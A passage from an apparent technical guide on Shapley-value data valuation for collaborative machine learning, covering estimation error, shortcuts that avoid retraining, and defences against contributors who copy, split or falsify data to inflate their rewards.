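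Errors spread further when the rewards are models, because the rho-Shapley rule divides every share by the largest. After 25 random orders in the running example, a typical error in A's share is 0.4. If the estimates are 4.4, 2.6 and 3 and the rewards are money, A gains what B loses and C is unaffected. If the rewards are models and ρ is 1, A still gets 10, but C's reward falls from 7.5 to 6.8, even though the estimate of C's share is exact. The drop is smaller when ρ is smaller. At ρ = 0.5, C's reward falls from 8.7 to 8.3.

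When several parties are close to the top, the highest estimate tends to be too high, since it usually belongs to a party that was lucky in the sampling. Everyone else's reward is then too low. If the two identical hospitals have estimates of 5.5 and 4.5, one gets the best model and the other gets a model worth 8.2.

### Randomness in training

Training on every coalition removes sampling error, but not the noise from random choices in training, which Wang and Jia's test on 20 images illustrated. The weights in the Shapley formula determine how much this noise affects each share. If scores from repeated runs on the same data have a standard deviation of τ (tau), and the mediator trains each model once, the standard deviation of a party's share is 0.67τ with three parties and 0.19τ with ten. With ten parties, 83 per cent of the variance comes from three scores: those for the party's own data,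 for everyone else's data and for all the data together. Across all ten parties, these scores come from 21 models. Training each of them ten times adds 189 runs to the original 1,023 and halves the error from training noise.

The mediator has to train the same coalition several times with different random settings to measure this noise. Sampling more orders does not remove the noise if the mediator stores each score and reuses it. Fixing the random settings in advance does not remove it either, because the result becomes repeatable but still depends on one arbitrary choice of settings.

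A finite validation set adds further error. With 1,000 records, an accuracy of 90 per cent has a standard error of about one percentage point. Ghorbani and Zou argue that there is no need to estimate the shares more precisely than the test set allows. The shares are also uncertain because each party could have happened to collect different records, and retraining on the same records cannot reveal this uncertainty.

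### When to stop and what to report

A common rule is to stop sampling when the estimates settle down. Lin and colleagues (2025) compare the latest estimates with five earlier ones and stop when the average relative change is below 5 per cent. This is convenient for comparing algorithms but risky for setting rewards, because an average changes less as it includes more draws, even if it is still wrong. With random orders in the running example, the rule would typically stop after about 13 orders, when the standard error of A's share is still 14 per cent of the share's true value.

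The mediator should use the standard errors instead. For permutation sampling, a party's standard error is the standard deviation of its measured contributions divided by √m. With ten parties, a margin of 2.8 standard errors on each side of every estimate gives about 95 per cent confidence that all the true shares lie within their margins. If the mediator samples in reversed pairs, it should treat each pair's average as a single draw. The parties can agree beforehand on the widest acceptable margin, in pounds or in model quality, and on a maximum number of runs. The mediator should check the margins only at a few scheduled points, because stopping as soon as they look narrow enough makes them less reliable.

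For up to ten or twelve parties, the simplest plan is to train on every coalition and repeat the most influential runs. With twelve parties, this takes 4,095 runs, not counting repeats. For larger groups, the error allowed in the estimated shares should reflect the size of the shares. Tamine and colleagues show that an estimator's error relative to the exact shares must shrink faster than (log n)/n as the number of parties n grows.

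Each party should receive its estimated share and reward, the margin of error for both, the method, the number of runs and the amount of training noise. For model rewards, the mediator can find the margin by repeatedly resampling the orders it has drawn and recalculating the largest share and every reward each time. The mediator should also say which parties it cannot rank with confidence. If B's estimate is 2.9 and C's is 3.1, each with a margin of 0.3, the difference is too small to justify giving C a better model, and the agreement could require equal rewards in such cases. If the budget runs out before the margins are narrow enough, the parties can accept wider ones or use methods that estimate the shares without retraining.

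## Estimating the shares without retraining

A large image classifier or language model can take days to train, so even a few hundred runs are impractical. Several methods therefore train only one model, or one per party, and replace the models that other coalitions would have trained with something easier to compute. A mediator can reduce sampling error by sampling more orders of joining, but more computation cannot remove the error these substitutes introduce, because the estimates approach the shares of a different game.

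### Nearest-neighbour models

A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training. To diagnose a new patient, it finds the K most similar patients on record and counts their diagnoses. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, define the value of a set of records as the number of correct labels among its K nearest records, divided by K. For this measure they found an exact formula. Number the N records from nearest to farthest, and let yᵢ be 1 if record i has the correct label and 0 if not. If N is at least K, the Shapley values are

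s(N) = y(N) / N,

s(i) = s(i + 1) + (yᵢ − yᵢ₊₁) / K × min(K, i) / i.

The second line compares two adjacent records in the ranking. Once K nearer records have joined, neither can affect the result. Before that, swapping one for the other changes the score by (yᵢ − yᵢ₊₁)/K. In a random order, record i is equally likely to take any place among the i nearest records, so the probability that it joins before K nearer records do is min(K, i)/i.

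Suppose K is 1 and there are three records. The nearest and third-nearest have the correct label, and the second-nearest has a wrong one. The third is worth 1/3, the second 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the first −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. These values add up to 1, the value of all three records together. With several test patients, the mediator averages the results. Sorting takes most of the time. Jia and colleagues needed 0.78 seconds per test image for 60,000 training images and 203 seconds for ten million.

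These values are for single records, and they do not generally add up to a hospital's share. If the first and third records belong to one hospital and the second to another, the sums are 7/6 and −1/6. With the hospitals as players, the shares are 1 and 0, because adding the second hospital never changes a coalition's score. The exact calculation for M parties takes on the order of M^K steps per test record. If K is 1, only each party's nearest record matters, and the calculation takes on the order of M log M steps. With ten hospitals, the mediator can score all 1,023 coalitions directly without training anything, so it doesn't need a special formula.

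Many nearest-neighbour models give closer records more weight. For regression with such weights, the earlier exact method took about N^K steps. Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, reduced this by grouping sets of neighbours with the same total weight so that each group can be summed together. With K = 5 and 100,000 training records, their method takes 8.5 seconds per test record. When they gave permutation sampling the same amount of time, the Kendall correlation between its ranking and the exact one fell from 0.93 with 150 records to 0.34 with 100,000.

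An exact answer for the stand-in is useful only if the stand-in resembles the real model. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) notes that researchers in various fields have used nearest-neighbour classifiers as proxies for other algorithms. When Jia and colleagues applied these classifiers to image features from a pretrained neural network, the classifiers were 80 to 83 per cent accurate on one dataset, compared with 87 for logistic regression, and 90 to 98 per cent on another, compared with 96. But similar accuracy on the full data does not guarantee similar shares, because the shares also depend on the scores of all the smaller coalitions. Logistic regression may find the main trend in a few hundred records, while a nearest-neighbour model keeps improving as it gains records from similar patients. A hospital that adds many ordinary records could then earn much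 more under the stand-in than under logistic regression.

### Valuing updates round by round

In each round of federated learning, the server can test a coalition by applying only its members' updates to the current shared model and measuring the prediction error, or loss, on a validation set. The coalition's value in that round is the fall in this loss. The server calculates each contributor's Shapley value for every round and adds these values across rounds, which takes many tests but no extra training.

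If everyone takes part in every round, the falls in loss add up to the total improvement over training, so the shares do too. However, a coalition in round ten starts from a model that all the parties have helped to train, so its score for that round doesn't measure what it would have achieved by training from the beginning.

Suppose two hospitals' datasets each have a value of 6 alone and also a value of 6 together, so each hospital's Shapley value is 3. One hospital has 300 records and the other has 100, and the server weights their updates in proportion. If the updates point in the same direction and each step is small, the larger hospital gets three quarters of the credit in every round. Summed over all rounds, the hospitals get 4.5 and 1.5, although their datasets are equally useful to every coalition.

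With many parties, even one round has too many coalitions to test. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Heroes*, first compress the updates and group similar ones into about √n clusters for n parties. They estimate each cluster's Shapley value from 50 random orders, then divide it among the cluster's members. A member's score, s, is large if its update is large and points in a direction that lowers the validation loss. The validation gradient used in the score is scaled to length 1. Members with a score of zero or less get nothing, and the others share the cluster's value in proportion to exp(s/τ), with τ (tau) set to 0.05 in the experiments.

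| Data | Parties | Rank correlation with reference | Time per round | Time for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 16 | 0.985 | 0.5 s | 18,500 s |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | 0.965 | 14.2 s | 19,200 s |
| Handwriting | 500 | 0.952 | 7.4 s | 9,500 s |
| Text from a programming forum | 1,000 | 0.941 | 25.5 s | 24,000 s |

The reference values for the photographs come from an exact calculation over all coalitions, and the rest come from permutation sampling with 10,000 orders. The exact calculation took about 0.28 seconds per coalition, far too little time to train a model for the experiment's 200 rounds. The correlations therefore appear to show that the estimates agree with values from the one-round game, not with values from retraining.

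The correlation fell to 0.45 when all parties had the same mix of data, which left the clusters arbitrary. This failure is less serious if the datasets are also similar in size, because the true shares should then be similar. The exponential split is more worrying because it can exaggerate small differences within a cluster. If two members' scores differ by 0.25, one gets e⁵, or 148, times as much as the other, so they would divide a cluster value of 10 into 9.93 and 0.07. Yet their Shapley values may be close, since members of a cluster send similar updates. A rank correlation does not measure this exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues want to reward unusual but useful data, and in the X-ray test the method almost always ranked hospitals that had exclusive examples of a rare condition above other honest hospitals. The method is therefore useful for finding valuable contributors, but its split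 is a poor basis for deciding how much more to pay them.

### Gradient scores from a single training run

A gradient shows how a small change in each of a model's parameters would change its loss. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to value each training example while the model trains. As Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Ripple Shapley*, the simplest version estimates an example's contribution in each step as

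learning rate × (gradient on the validation data · gradient on the example),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. With gradients of (1, 1) and (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the example lowers the validation loss by about 0.3. The contribution is negative if learning from the example makes the validation predictions worse.

These estimates assume that the effects of examples within a step add up. Each example then contributes the same amount to every coalition it joins, so that amount is its Shapley value and there is no need to evaluate coalitions. A hospital's share is the sum of its records' scores. The assumption ignores overlap between examples within a step. The estimates still account for overlap between steps, because the gradients shrink as the model learns what the examples have in common. In one of the tests by Cheng and colleagues,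 replacing the sampled orders of clusters with an additive score lowered the correlation with the reference from 0.96 to 0.58.

Ripple Shapley adds an estimate of how each update affects later rounds. For every later round, it multiplies the update's initial effect by roughly 1 − learning rate × curvature, where curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, this factor is 0.8, so about a third of the effect remains after five rounds and about 1 per cent after twenty. A real model has a matrix of curvatures, which Zeng and colleagues approximate using only its most important directions. In their tests, most of these later effects had settled after about 20 rounds.

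Over 100 rounds, the method took 985 seconds, about twice as long as training without valuation. Three earlier Shapley methods took 4,532, 48,283 and 61,438 seconds. The method was therefore 4.6 times as fast as the fastest of them and 62 times as fast as the slowest, which is the widely quoted figure.

Zeng and colleagues did not compare their scores with true Shapley values, arguing that numerical agreement is weak evidence of practical usefulness. Instead, they used the scores to weight the parties' updates. When some training images came from classes outside the task, this weighting improved accuracy by more than 10 per cent on average over the other methods. This is good evidence that the scores identify harmful data during training, but not that they would divide a budget correctly, since useful weights only have to favour the better updates.

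The method also gives identical datasets different values if one party joins early and the other joins only in the last rounds. Zeng and colleagues compare this to the advantage of entering a market first. The parties may want to reward early joining, but they should do so deliberately, as with the time-aware rules described earlier, rather than as a side effect of the estimation method.

Gradient shortcuts can also replace full training within a sampling method. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that this made each score much faster to compute, but the scores varied more, which could increase the number needed before the estimates settled. Combining the shortcut with truncation reduced this problem.

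### Combining fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning adapts an existing language model with additional data. In December 2025, Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann proposed approximating Shapley values for such data through arithmetic on language models. The general idea is to fine-tune a separate model for each party and combine these models to imitate the one a coalition would have trained. Ten parties would then need ten fine-tuning runs instead of 1,023, although the mediator would still have to score the combinations.

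One simple form of the arithmetic averages the changes that fine-tuning makes to the logarithm of each word's probability. Suppose two words are equally likely under the original model and under B's model, but the first is four times as likely as the second under A's model. Averaging the changes for A and B makes the first word twice as likely as the second. If A and B have identical data and models, averaging changes nothing, so this method correctly gives copied data no extra value in a coalition that already includes the original data.

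Averaging cannot reproduce what a model can learn only by training on several datasets together. In the earlier example, one hospital has scans and another has the matching diagnoses. Training on both datasets could produce a diagnostic model, but averaging the hospitals' models would not. The mediator should therefore fine-tune a model on the pooled data of each of a few coalitions, especially those whose members have complementary data, and compare the scores with those of the averaged models.

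### A formula for large groups

Tamine and colleagues (2026) show that the Shapley formula becomes much simpler when there are many parties. Let I be the number of parties, nᵢ the number of records that party i holds, and n̄ the average number per party. Then

φᵢ ≈ nᵢ × cᵢ × H(I − 1) / (I × n̄),

where H(I − 1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1) and cᵢ is the party's signal. The signal measures how quickly the pool's value would rise if its mix of data began to shift towards party i's. To define it, represent each record as a list of numbers, and let μᵢ be the average of party i's records and μ* the average for the whole population of records. If F gives the value of a dataset with a particular average, then

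cᵢ = ∇F(μ*) · (μᵢ − μ*).

The second factor is how party i's data differs from the usual mix. The gradient ∇F(μ*) identifies the differences that affect the value.

A coalition of k other parties has about k × n̄ records. When party i joins a large coalition, its records make up roughly nᵢ/(k × n̄) of the pool and move the average that fraction of the way to μᵢ. The coalition's value then rises by about nᵢcᵢ/(k × n̄). The Shapley value gives every coalition size a weight of 1/I, and adding up the 1/k terms gives the harmonic sum.

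H(9)/10 is 0.283 for 10 parties, and H(99)/100 is 0.052 for 100 parties. A party with twice the average number of records and a signal of 0.1 therefore has an estimated value of 0.057 among 10 parties and 0.010 among 100. Increasing the number of parties tenfold reduces the estimate by a factor of only about 5.5, because small coalitions keep the same total weight as large ones.

The result relies on three main assumptions:

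- The value depends smoothly on the average of the records, and only on that average. Doubling every record in the pool would leave the value unchanged, so the formula misses the benefit of having more data of the same kind.
- The other parties are independent draws from a common population. They can differ from one another, but a group of hospitals that all copied the same records would violate the assumption.
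- The sizes of the datasets and the numbers that represent the records are bounded.

Another obstacle to using the formula for payments is that the estimated values add up to about zero, whereas the true shares add up to v(N). This is because μ* is the average of everyone's records, so the signals, weighted by dataset size, average zero across the population. The formula describes how a party's share differs from the typical one and leaves out an average of v(N)/I per party. If ten parties' pooled data is worth 0.4, it leaves out an average of 0.04 per party, compared with the 0.057 in the example.

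For a party with a strong signal, the omission slowly matters less as the group grows. The formula's error shrinks in proportion to 1/I and the party's share in proportion to (log I)/I, so the error relative to the share shrinks in proportion to 1/log I. This relative error roughly halves between 10 and 100 parties, and roughly halves again by 10,000.

DU-Shapley, which Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the same regularity but still measures the value of data. For each coalition size k, it replaces the possible coalitions with one pool of typical size, which is k times the average size of the other parties' datasets. It then measures how much party i adds to each pool and averages the results over all sizes. Ten parties would need at most 190 training runs, and fewer if the mediator can estimate the scores from a curve relating value to the amount of data. The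 method treats the other parties as interchangeable, so it can miss overlap between two particular parties, such as A and B in the running example.

Tamine and colleagues (2026) prove that, under their assumptions and if party i's signal is not zero, DU-Shapley's relative error also approaches zero as the group grows. In their tests on artificial data with up to 3,500 parties, DU-Shapley moved steadily closer to the large-group formula. The value function in those tests was a smooth curve that satisfied the assumptions, so the results don't show how accurate DU-Shapley is with trained models.

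### Which fairness guarantees survive

Exact nearest-neighbour values satisfy all four Shapley axioms in the nearest-neighbour game, and exact round-by-round values satisfy them in each round's game. But the parties agreed to divide the value of retrained models, and both kinds of values can violate the axioms in that game. For example, the round-by-round shares of the hospitals with 300 and 100 records violate symmetry in the agreed game, even though they are correct for every round's game.

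Some methods also redefine the axioms. Cheng and colleagues state that their method satisfies the null-party axiom exactly, but they prove that a party gets nothing if its update does not point in a helpful direction. Parties with harmful data therefore also get nothing, as do parties whose data would have helped a different coalition. They prove symmetry only for parties with identical updates, while the axiom covers all parties with equal contributions, even if their data differ. They do not claim linearity, which the exponential split breaks. Zeng and colleagues similarly define symmetry as equal treatment of examples with identical gradients at the same stage of training.

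Estimation errors matter more when the rewards are models. If a shortcut estimates a party's share as zero, the ρ-Shapley rule gives that party a worthless model for every positive ρ, even if its own data is worth 5. A zero estimate should never leave a party that has a positive stand-alone value with less than its own model. For parties with positive estimates, the mediator can guarantee individual rationality by measuring v(N) and each party's stand-alone value, which takes n + 1 training runs, and choosing ρ accordingly.

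The parties can avoid the mismatch by adopting the substitute game in their agreement, for instance by defining v as the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier. The axioms then apply to the game they chose, and the shares are no longer estimates for a different game. The parties must still decide whether the chosen game measures what they want to reward.

### Checking a shortcut before using it

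The mediator can test a shortcut on a few parties whose exact values it can compute. The parties should agree on the largest acceptable error before they see any results, for example two percentage points of the total for each share.

1. Choose about five parties, which need 31 training runs, most of them on much less data than the full pool. Include the largest party, one with unusual data and two whose data probably overlaps. For a method that uses clusters, include several parties from the same cluster.
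2. Train on every coalition of these parties, using the agreed model and measure, and repeat the most influential runs to estimate the training noise.
3. Run the shortcut on the same five parties alone. Their shares from the full group would not be comparable, because a Shapley value depends on who else takes part.
4. Compare the payments or model rewards as well as the ranking. If the exact shares of three parties are 4, 3.1 and 2.9 and a shortcut gives 9, 0.6 and 0.4, the rank correlation is a perfect 1. With a budget of £500,000, the second party would get £30,000 instead of £155,000.
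5. Add cases with known answers. Two random halves of one party's data should receive nearly equal shares, and an exact copy should receive the same share as the original.
6. If the value function has diminishing returns, check the full group too, using what each party adds when it joins last and first as the limits for its share. In the running example, A's share must lie between 2 and 6, B's between 1 and 5, and C's must be exactly 3.

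Cheng and colleagues recommend a similar check on a small calibration set before using their method on compressed models. A test with five parties can miss problems that appear with a hundred, so the mediator should repeat it on a second, randomly chosen subset. If the shortcut fails either test, the mediator can try another or return to sampling coalitions and report wider margins of error.

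## Copied, split and falsified data

Even when shares are calculated exactly, a party can unfairly raise its own by submitting the same data under several names, splitting one dataset among several companies, or sending false data or false model updates. Some defences against one of these tactics make another more profitable.

### Copies under a second name

Suppose B in the running example registers a second party and submits the same records again. The copy adds nothing to any coalition that already has the original. Han and colleagues prove that if data also has diminishing returns, copying never lowers a party's total Shapley payment.

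This is because, in any order of joining, only the first of B's identities to arrive adds anything. Inserting another identity either leaves B's first arrival where it was or makes it earlier. If it is earlier, B joins a subset of the coalition it would otherwise have joined, and with diminishing returns it adds at least as much there.

The effect on the payment is a shift in weights. B's average contributions to coalitions of zero, one and two other parties are 5, 3 and 1, which normally count equally. With n original parties and k copies, the weight on coalitions of s other parties becomes

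(k + 1)/(n + k) × (n − 1 choose s) / (n + k − 1 choose s).

The weights still add up to 1, but they move towards small coalitions, where B's data is worth most.

| B's identities | Weights on sizes 0, 1 and 2 | B's total | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 3.67 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.83, 0.15, 0.02 | 4.64 | 2.36 | 3 |

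B's gain comes entirely from A. One copy moves about £33,000 of a £500,000 budget. The first copy raises B's share the most. As B adds more, it almost always arrives before A, so its total approaches 5, the value of its data alone. No party can get more than its stand-alone value this way, so C, whose data overlaps with nobody's, gains nothing by copying. A can retaliate with a copy of its own, which restores the shares to 4 and 3, but the mediator must then score 31 coalitions instead of seven.

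Copying data lowers a contributor's reward when datasets complement each other. If one hospital's scans and another's diagnoses are worth 1 together and nothing apart, each hospital gets 1/2. If the first hospital enters its scans twice, it earns something only in the orderings where the diagnoses come before both copies. These are a third of all orderings, so its total reward falls to 1/3.

Using two identities also leaves B worse off in the running example when the rewards are models. With ρ at 1, A still gets a model worth 10, but each of B's identities has a Shapley value of 1.83 and gets a model worth 10 × 1.83/3.33 = 5.5. Under one name, B would have received a model worth 7.5. B cannot add the two models together as it could two payments, provided that any noise the mediator injects is the same in both.

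A party might still copy its data to hurt a competitor. If B uses four identities, A's Shapley value falls to 2.8, below C's. C then gets the best model, and A's model is worth only 9.33. But the reward for each of B's identities also falls, to 3.5, which is less than B could achieve alone.

### Rules that resist copying

Under the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, adding one copy doesn't change a party's total. With k copies besides the original, the total is (k + 1)/2ᵏ times what it was, so B gets 3 with one or two identities, 2.25 with three and almost nothing with ten. Under leave-one-out, even a single copy reduces B's payment to zero, because removing either identity alone changes nothing.

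This protection disappears if the mediator scales the payments to a fixed budget. Copying leaves B's Banzhaf value at 3 but lowers A's from 4 to 3, since A is now less likely to find the shared information missing. The values add up to 9, and scaling them back to 10 gives B 3.33, which is more than it would receive without the copy.

Like the Shapley value, any rule that pays out the full value (efficiency) and rewards identical contributions equally (symmetry) makes copying profitable in some cases, unless copies can be traced to the same contributor. Suppose A and B hold the same data, worth 1, and nobody else takes part. Each must get a half. If B enters its data twice under different identities, there are three identical parties and each must get a third, so B collects two thirds.

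Han and colleagues give up efficiency in their Robust Shapley value, which lowers the weight of each small coalition to that of a middle-sized one. In the running example it pays A 3, B 2.17 and C 2.5, and B's total falls to 2 if it makes a copy. The rule keeps symmetry, linearity and zero pay for useless data, but C now gets less than the 3 it adds to every coalition. The mediator can safely return the remaining 2.33 to the funder, but sharing it out in proportion would bring back the incentive to copy.

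A copier may alter its records slightly to escape a check for duplicates. Han and colleagues show that this gains the copier little under a robust rule. If the altered copies are as useful to the other parties as exact ones, and each adds at most ε to the value of a coalition that already has another version, then a copier with k + 1 identities gains at most (k + 1)ε more than it would with exact copies. With two identities and ε = 0.05, the extra gain is at most 0.1.

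Another approach is to charge for each identity. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) describes a market where every seller of data must also buy a model. When all the parties want the same model, each pays for the improvement over what its own data could achieve. The market then divides the fees according to the Shapley values of a game that counts both the model's quality and its members' improvements.

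In the running example, B pays 5 and receives 4.41, a net cost of 0.59. With two identities it pays 10 and receives 6.77, so its net cost rises to 3.23, and the second model is no use to it. Ohrimenko and colleagues prove that a party cannot gain by copying its data when data becomes more valuable in combination, the opposite of diminishing returns. They note that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the running example the fee deters copying without it. Nguyen and colleagues' payments between parties have a similar effect here, raising B's net payment from 1 to 5.33.

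Fees exclude parties without cash, however. For a few hospitals, it is simpler to check who they are.

### Shell companies

A duplicate check cannot detect a party that divides its data without copying anything. In the earlier example, two hospitals each have 100 measurements of the same quantity. Each set is worth 3.33 bits alone, the two together are worth 3.83, and each hospital gets half of the reward. If the second hospital splits its measurements between two companies, with 50 each, its combined share rises to 60 per cent. With ten companies of ten measurements each, it gets 72 per cent, although the pool contains the same data.

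Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prove that splitting raises a group's expected total when all the data comes from the same distribution and the average value U(s) of s records satisfies

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0.

In machine learning, the gain from each additional piece of data often falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Small datasets are then worth a lot when they join early, and a hospital that splits its data among ten companies has ten chances to join early.

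Their remedy is to treat each record as a player and pay each party the sum of its records' Shapley values. Moving a record from one company to another then changes nothing. They derive this rule, the Faithful Group Shapley Value, from five axioms. Linearity and efficiency are the same as for the ordinary Shapley value, and the other three are:

- **Null player:** a group gets zero if none of its records, separately or together, ever changes the value of any set of data.
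- **Symmetry:** two groups of equal size get the same if their records match one to one, so that swapping matching records never changes a value.
- **Faithfulness:** a group's payment does not depend on how the remaining data is divided into groups.

The only rule that satisfies all five axioms pays each group the sum of its records' Shapley values. When every record is its own group, the axioms reduce to Shapley's, so each record gets its Shapley value. If some records then merge into one group and the rest stay separate, the separate records keep their payments by faithfulness. By efficiency, the merged group gets the remainder, which is the sum of its own records' values. Faithfulness also means that regrouping the other records cannot change this payment.

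The rule no longer gives equal rewards to parties whose datasets are equally useful. In the earlier example with three interchangeable patient records, the hospital that holds two gets two thirds of the reward instead of half.

The rule also encourages contributors to duplicate records. If the second hospital enters its one record three times, it holds three of the five identical records and gets three fifths of the reward. If the hospitals were the players, the extra copies would earn nothing, because they do not change the value of the hospital's dataset. The faithful rule therefore needs a reliable check for duplicates, including slightly altered ones.

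Estimating every record's value and adding up the results also takes far more computation. For a group that holds a fixed fraction of the n records, the number of training runs grows roughly with n². Lee and colleagues reduce this to roughly n times powers of log n. Their algorithm starts from the group's share of the records and corrects it for quality. For each larger coalition size, it draws a coalition with a typical mix of data and compares the effect of adding one record from the group with that of adding one from outside. It estimates the small sizes separately.

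The accuracy guarantee assumes that one record makes little difference to a large dataset. With 3,000 records as players, even a single comparison for each coalition size would take about 6,000 training runs, while three hospitals as players need seven. A small group would do better to check who owns each participating company and count companies with the same owner as one party.

### False updates during valuation

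In federated learning, the parties keep their data, so the mediator depends on them to train the models for each coalition. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a party can exploit this by training honestly for the final model, then sending false updates when the mediator retrains on smaller coalitions to calculate the shares. The attack doesn't make the final model worse, so the model's quality doesn't reveal it.

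Suppose each party's data consists of several blocks, such as records from different clinics, and each block has its own Shapley value. The sum of a party's block values is a weighted sum of the coalitions' scores. The weight on a coalition's score is positive if the party owns a larger fraction of the blocks in that coalition than of all blocks, and negative if it owns a smaller fraction. To raise its total, the party can secretly train on its entire dataset when the weight is positive and on corrupted data when it is negative.

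Suppose any one of three blocks is enough to reach a value of 1, and an attacker owns two of them. If it submits honest updates, its share is 2/3. Two coalitions contain one of the attacker's blocks and the other party's block. The attacker owns half the blocks in each, less than its two-thirds of all blocks, so each coalition's score has a negative weight, −1/6, in the attacker's share. If false updates lower both scores from 1 to 1/2, the attacker's share rises from 2/3 to 5/6 and the other party's falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

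Across several federated learning tasks, the attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by an average of 77 per cent and its leave-one-out value by 97 per cent. Hiding which coalition is being trained does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can estimate which way to cheat on average. It is impossible if the mediator holds all the data and trains the models itself.

For projects that cannot pool their data, Zheng and colleagues propose Truth-Shapley. It first calculates each party's Shapley value, treating each party as a single player, then divides that amount among the party's blocks in a similar way. Under this rule, a party takes part only in coalitions that use its whole dataset, and all of those have positive weights in its total. The party therefore wants all of them to score as well as possible.

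This makes honesty a party's best strategy if the party believes its full dataset is the best it could use in any coalition. The assumption is reasonable, since a party with better data would presumably have used it for the final model. Zheng and colleagues also prove that any linear and efficient rule that guarantees honesty in this sense must calculate a party's total from whole datasets only.

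That theorem rules out the Faithful Group Shapley Value, which depends on the scores of partial datasets. Truth-Shapley does not protect against shell companies, because its totals are ordinary Shapley values with parties as players. A federated project therefore cannot use the division rule to stop both attacks, so it has to verify either who owns the parties or how they trained.

Two other studies suggest that contribution scores in distributed training are easy to distort. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2025) found that attackers could change the scores substantially, and that the server's method of combining updates could do so even without an attack. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, a single participant inflated its score by adding small batches of synthetic data, without reducing the joint model's quality.

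### A score that rewards honesty

Even a mediator that holds all the data cannot easily tell whether the data are true. Sim and colleagues (2026) address this by calculating the log-likelihood score described earlier on a validation set that no party has seen.

A contributor's expected score is highest when the model's probabilities match those implied by its true records. Suppose a hospital's true records imply that a hidden patient has a 70 per cent chance of heart disease. If the model gives 70 per cent, the hospital expects a log-likelihood of 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 = −0.61. This falls to −0.76 if the hospital manipulates its records so that the model gives 90 per cent, and to −0.69 if the model gives 50 per cent. Submitting every record twice under one name resembles the 90 per cent case, because it makes the model too confident.

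The guarantee needs three assumptions:

- **A1:** The parties agree on a Bayesian model, including the prior and how each party's data and the validation set depend on the parameters. The relationships can differ, so a hospital with less precise instruments can declare this.
- **A2:** The validation set really does follow the agreed model.
- **A3:** Each party believes that the others' submissions follow the agreed model too, for instance because it expects them to be honest.

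Write D* for party i's true data and D for what it submits. The party does not know the validation set, T, but its true data gives each possible T a probability p(T | D*). By submitting D instead of D*, it expects to lose

Σ p(T | D*) × log( p(T | D*) / p(T | D) ),

summed over all possible validation sets. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the predictions are the same.

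The same argument covers coalitions. If A3 holds, party i expects any coalition it joins to score best when it contributes its true data, whatever data the other members hold. Its Shapley value is an average of v(C with i) − v(C). Party i cannot affect the second term, and honesty maximises the expected value of the first in every coalition, so honesty maximises the expected Shapley value. If everyone else is honest, no party can expect to gain by lying, which makes honesty a Nash equilibrium. The proof works for every semivalue and for estimates that are correct on average, such as those from permutation sampling, but not for truncated estimates.

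There may be other equilibria. The honest one gives the highest expected total, and Sim and colleagues argue that the parties would therefore prefer it, but one party could still do better in an equilibrium with a lower total. The proof also covers only one liar at a time, so it does not rule out collusion.

A3 is necessary because a party's reward depends on other parties' data. If a hospital suspects that another has submitted false records, it may want to distort its own to compensate. Rewarding each party only for the score of its own data alone would remove this problem but ignore overlap between datasets. Beta Shapley with extra weight on small coalitions is a compromise that is less exposed to other parties' false data than the Shapley value, but also less fair.

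### What the experiments found

Sim and colleagues tested the mechanism with three parties on artificial data, heart disease records, power plant output and images of blood cells. One party submitted either its true data or one of five manipulated versions:

- half of the data
- the data with noise or errors in the outcomes
- three copies of the data
- the data plus invented records with wrong labels
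- the data with noise in the inputs

On the first three datasets, that party's Shapley value, averaged over 20 validation sets, was highest when it was honest. On the blood cell images, it was slightly higher when the party submitted three copies, because the agreed prior was too uncertain and the copies made the predictions appropriately more confident.

Duplication was also the hardest strategy to deter in larger groups. With 20 parties and artificial data, submitting three copies of the data earned almost the same as honesty (0.01605 against 0.01608), while submitting half of the data earned only 0.01099. With six parties and the blood cell images, duplication earned 1.167 and honesty 1.160, although the table's caption states that honesty did best. Duplication could also increase a party's reward when another party's data was very noisy, because the extra copies of good records outweighed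 the bad ones. The evidence that the score deters noise, invention and withholding is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it deters duplication.

In the version without a separate validation set, the mediator holds back some of each party's data for testing. When it held back half, duplicating records raised a party's reward on the artificial data, perhaps because the copies made up for the missing records. Sim and colleagues recommend holding back less. A malicious party can also hurt the others in this version, because its invented records become part of their test. In the experiments, such records lowered the other parties' rewards.

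### Two limits on the guarantee

The proof works if the mediator pays a fixed price per unit of Shapley value and sets that price before seeing the data. The funder must therefore accept that the total payment will vary. The proof fails if the mediator instead divides a fixed sum in proportion to the shares, because a lie can then change both a party's share and the sum of all the shares. A cap on each reward also weakens the incentive. In one test with a cap of 0.06, the party earned the maximum whether it submitted its data once or three times.

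The rho-Shapley rule has the same problem because it divides by the largest Shapley value. Sim and colleagues prove a weaker result for proportional rewards. They show that honesty maximises a party's expected share divided by the expected largest share, with a small constant added to the divisor if necessary, which is not the same as maximising the expected reward.

The second limit is the assumption that each party submits only one dataset. The example of the two hospitals with 100 measurements each shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the validation set is large enough to reveal the measured quantity almost exactly, and the mediator treats all submissions as independent.

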